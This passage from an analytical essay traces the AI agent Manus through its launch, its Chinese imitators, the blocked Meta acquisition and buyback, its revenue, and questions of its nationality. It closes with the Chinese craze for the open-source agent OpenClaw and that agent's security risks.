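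But much of what Chen liked was Butterfly Effect's own work, including the window for watching the agent, the replays and the stored instructions. That June, Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) likewise credited the company with giving AI "a face, a memory" instead of building bigger models. The product was less clearly original, since Manus operated websites through Browser Use, which others had written, and OpenAI's Operator already let users watch a remote browser and take control of it. Butterfly Effect's achievement was to combine research, browsing and file creation in one product that people without technical training could follow.

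### Chen's follow-up in June 2025

Chen developed the argument in *Manus has kick-started an AI agent boom in China*, which MIT Technology Review published in June 2025. By then several companies had released general-purpose agents. Genspark, led by two former Baidu executives, connected its agent directly to many outside tools, whereas Manus relied heavily on a browser. Flowith laid out each request as a point on a branching map, so users could go back and try another route. ByteDance was testing Coze Space, which used its own Doubao models and let users either guide the plan or leave the agent to carry it out. Chen also described agents from the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax that looked almost identical to Manus.

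Those lookalikes are good evidence that Manus influenced other Chinese developers. The title's claim that Manus started the boom is harder to support. Genspark released its agent in April, so its developers had probably begun work before they saw Manus, and American companies had already shown that there was a market for agents.

Ang Li, chief executive of Simular, a Californian startup that also builds agents, told Chen that Chinese startups had a huge advantage in designing consumer products. Li attributed this to fierce competition at home, which had taught them to work fast and attend to detail. This is an informed opinion, but Li offered no measurements to support it.

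Manus relied on Claude, and Anthropic did not offer its models in mainland China, so Manus was practically unusable there without a VPN, a service that can disguise a user's location. Visitors from mainland addresses saw a notice that the team was working on a version with Qwen. An engineer on ByteDance's agent project, who spoke anonymously, told Chen that the lack of Claude limited everything the team did in China. Other developers considered Qwen the best domestic substitute, though most said switching to it made their agents somewhat worse. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher at Stanford, expected the gap to close because so many model developers had started training models for agent work.

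The startups also had a financial reason to look abroad, where customers pay more. Xiao Hong had joked on a podcast that charging in dollars brought a sevenfold multiplier. Another founder, Melvin Chen, who had worked on the video editor CapCut at ByteDance, told The Information that his design agent, Lovart, had "a chance to run a global product". More than 100,000 people signed up for its test version within five days.

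Chen saw an advantage for large firms inside China. Tencent's WeChat combines messaging and payments with millions of small programs from other businesses. Tencent's president had told investors in May that the company was planning an agent for WeChat. Such an agent could order groceries or book a gym class through services already connected to the app, avoiding the captchas and blocked pages that had held up Manus in Chen's test. Pei argued that companies with many services of their own had a natural advantage in deploying agents at scale, but warned that problems such as authentication and liability remained unsolved.

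### From Benchmark to Meta and back

The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Butterfly Effect in April 2025. The US Treasury reviewed the investment in May under restrictions on investing in Chinese companies, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*, quotes Senator John Cornyn's complaint that Americans were helping to "subsidize our biggest adversary in AI".

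Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore that year, though accounts give different dates, which probably mark different stages of one move. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) links the move to the April funding round. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) puts it in July, when the company closed its Chinese offices. The Wire China (2026) traces the plan back to 2023, when the founders set up a Singapore company under a parent in the Cayman Islands. The privacy policy had described Manus as a product of the Singapore company since launch.

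On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) also reports that Meta promised Manus would end its services and operations in China. Manus was to keep selling subscriptions while its staff built agents for Meta's products.

The Chinese government opened an investigation in early 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, announced in one line that it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta maintained that the purchase had been lawful, but Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China would not let Meta keep Manus* that the company did not contest the order.

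The two companies then had to separate. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that at the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for company projects. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, but former investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (HSG), eventually paid $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) adds that Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part, and Tencent took over its stake and became the largest shareholder. By early September, Manus was operating independently under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

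On 28 September the company released Manus 2.0 and a separate app called Cue. Each agent in Cue has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer, and can spend money within a budget the user sets. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's example of a user who scans a restaurant's QR code and has an agent place the order. Manus had failed at this kind of errand in Wiggers's test the year before, and the company's example does not prove that it now succeeds. Cue, like Manus at its launch, required an invite code.

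Ten days later Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. The table shows how investors and Meta valued the company over less than two years.

| Date | Transaction | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Funding round before Manus | Nearly $100 million |
| April 2025 | Round led by Benchmark | About $500 million |
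| December 2025 | Purchase by Meta | More than $2 billion |
| August 2026 | Buyback from Meta | $2 billion |
| October 2026 | Round led by Boyu and IDG | Reportedly $4 billion |

### Paying customers

Manus found customers quickly. In December 2025, eight months after launch by its own count, it announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue and a total run rate of $125 million. A run rate projects revenue from a short recent period over a whole year, so it can overstate annual revenue if customers leave. By June 2026, the run rate had reportedly reached about $500 million (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026).

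Even with a generous allowance for how startups count revenue, these figures show that demand for Manus went beyond curiosity about invite codes, which was in doubt in March 2025. Many people kept paying after the launch publicity had faded, even though Manus completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Customers may have mostly given it smaller jobs, as Chen had advised, or been content to finish the work themselves.

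Revenue is a poor measure of how much Butterfly Effect contributed to the product's value, because base models improved greatly over the same period. An agent built on them would have become more useful even if its own software had not changed. Revenue also doesn't establish that the business is profitable. Manus lost money on every task at launch, and lower running costs were still a selling point of Manus 2.0. The company said that in one tested setup, the new system cost 32% less to run and finished tasks in 28.2% less time than the old one.

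The prices in the table also suggest some caution among investors. Meta paid at least 16 times the annualised revenue of December 2025, while a $4 billion valuation is about eight times the figure reported for June. The October investors may have worried about further government intervention, or about competition. Meta had launched its own personal agent, Muse, in September, and it quickly topped the app store charts.

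Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, wrote in mid-October that the company had made a "failed attempt to capture opportunities beyond China". That fits the sale to Meta, which failed to move the company itself out of the Chinese government's reach, but not the sale of subscriptions. Given how hard the product was to use in mainland China, most of the revenue very probably came from abroad.

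### Whether Manus is a Chinese product

Journalists have described Manus's nationality differently. In autumn 2026, Deutscher called it a Chinese startup, while Constantin said it was founded in China and is now based in Singapore. The difference matters for Chen's argument because Manus is her main example of what Chinese firms were doing with agents.

Manus's founders and early staff were Chinese, and they designed the product in China. By the end of 2025, though, the company had its headquarters and most of its employees in Singapore, its largest shareholder was American, and its software depended mainly on an American model. The Chinese government still treated the sale as subject to its control. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, explained the order by saying that China regards AI talent and capabilities as a "core national security asset". The commission gave no reasoning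 in its one-line statement, but the order makes more sense if the government was concerned with where the people and their know-how came from.

Crellin points out that moving to Singapore had let Manus avoid both American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told the news agency AFP that the authorities had tolerated the practice for a while and that the Manus case was "a major turning point" (quoted in VermögensZentrum's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). She thought the message was meant above all for China's own technology leaders. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* calls the order a blow to startups that had hoped to escape the rivalry between the two countries by incorporating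 elsewhere.

Anthropic applied a different test, based on ownership. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* notes that companies based in China already had no access to its commercial services. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese entities. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the rule applies wherever a company is incorporated. Manus kept using Claude after the change. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which operates from Singapore, removed it immediately, according to DIGITIMES's *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*.

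The Wire China took Anthropic's continued supply of Manus as one sign that American firms no longer saw Manus as Chinese. That may read too much into it, because under a rule about majority ownership, Anthropic could supply Manus without judging whether the product or the team was Chinese.

The buyback has made Manus's dependence on Claude riskier. In 2025, that dependence kept Manus out of the Chinese market. Tencent is now the largest shareholder, and if Chinese entities together hold more than half of the company, Anthropic's rule would cut Manus off from Claude. Switching to Chinese models would remove that risk and make the product easier to sell in China. The company has reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong, though a person familiar with the matter said the listing process would not begin before 2027.

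So Manus supports a narrower claim than the one Chen made. A team from China designed an agent that rivals copied, customers bought and Meta wanted, but the team used an American model and served mostly people outside China. Manus is much weaker evidence about how people in China would come to use agents.

### OpenClaw

Better evidence on that came a year later, in March 2026, when Chen reported for MIT Technology Review on the Chinese craze for OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on a user's own laptop or server and can manage documents, summarise email and do research. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) describes how demonstrations and tutorials spread across Chinese social media within weeks.

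An AI-generated digest that Caixin published with the article lists what large companies did next. Tencent offered one-click cloud installation and let people control the agent from a WeChat chat. Alibaba released a phone app for users who can't code, and ByteDance built OpenClaw features into its office software, Feishu. This bears out the argument in Chen's June article that companies with popular apps could reach users with agents most easily. Those companies didn't have to invent the agent, though, because anyone could use Steinberger's code.

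Pei's expectation about Chinese models also looks sound. Yang Fangxian, the founder of the software company 53AI, estimated that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. This is one businessman's estimate, and it doesn't show whether the results were equally good, but it suggests that developers in China no longer needed Claude to offer an agent people wanted. OpenClaw was an Austrian design, but people in China often ran it on Chinese models. Its spread there fits Chen's original remark about adoption better than Manus did, which was a Chinese design that used an American model and was sold abroad.

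Chen's OpenClaw report also covers privacy and security risks, which the Manus review did not discuss. OpenClaw can open files and control other programs on its host computer. If a user sets permissions carelessly or installs a malicious add-on, it could leak private data, let in ransomware or delete files by accident. China's industry ministry issued guidance through its vulnerability database, urging users to install updates, limit the agent's exposure and check add-ons carefully.

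Some of these dangers were smaller with Manus because it worked on a remote machine. But this left the user's work, and anything typed into the remote browser, on computers the company controlled. This affected users in August 2026, when Manus announced that legal requirements from the break with Meta obliged it to delete some of the data they had created since 29 December. They had 12 days to download what they wanted to keep.
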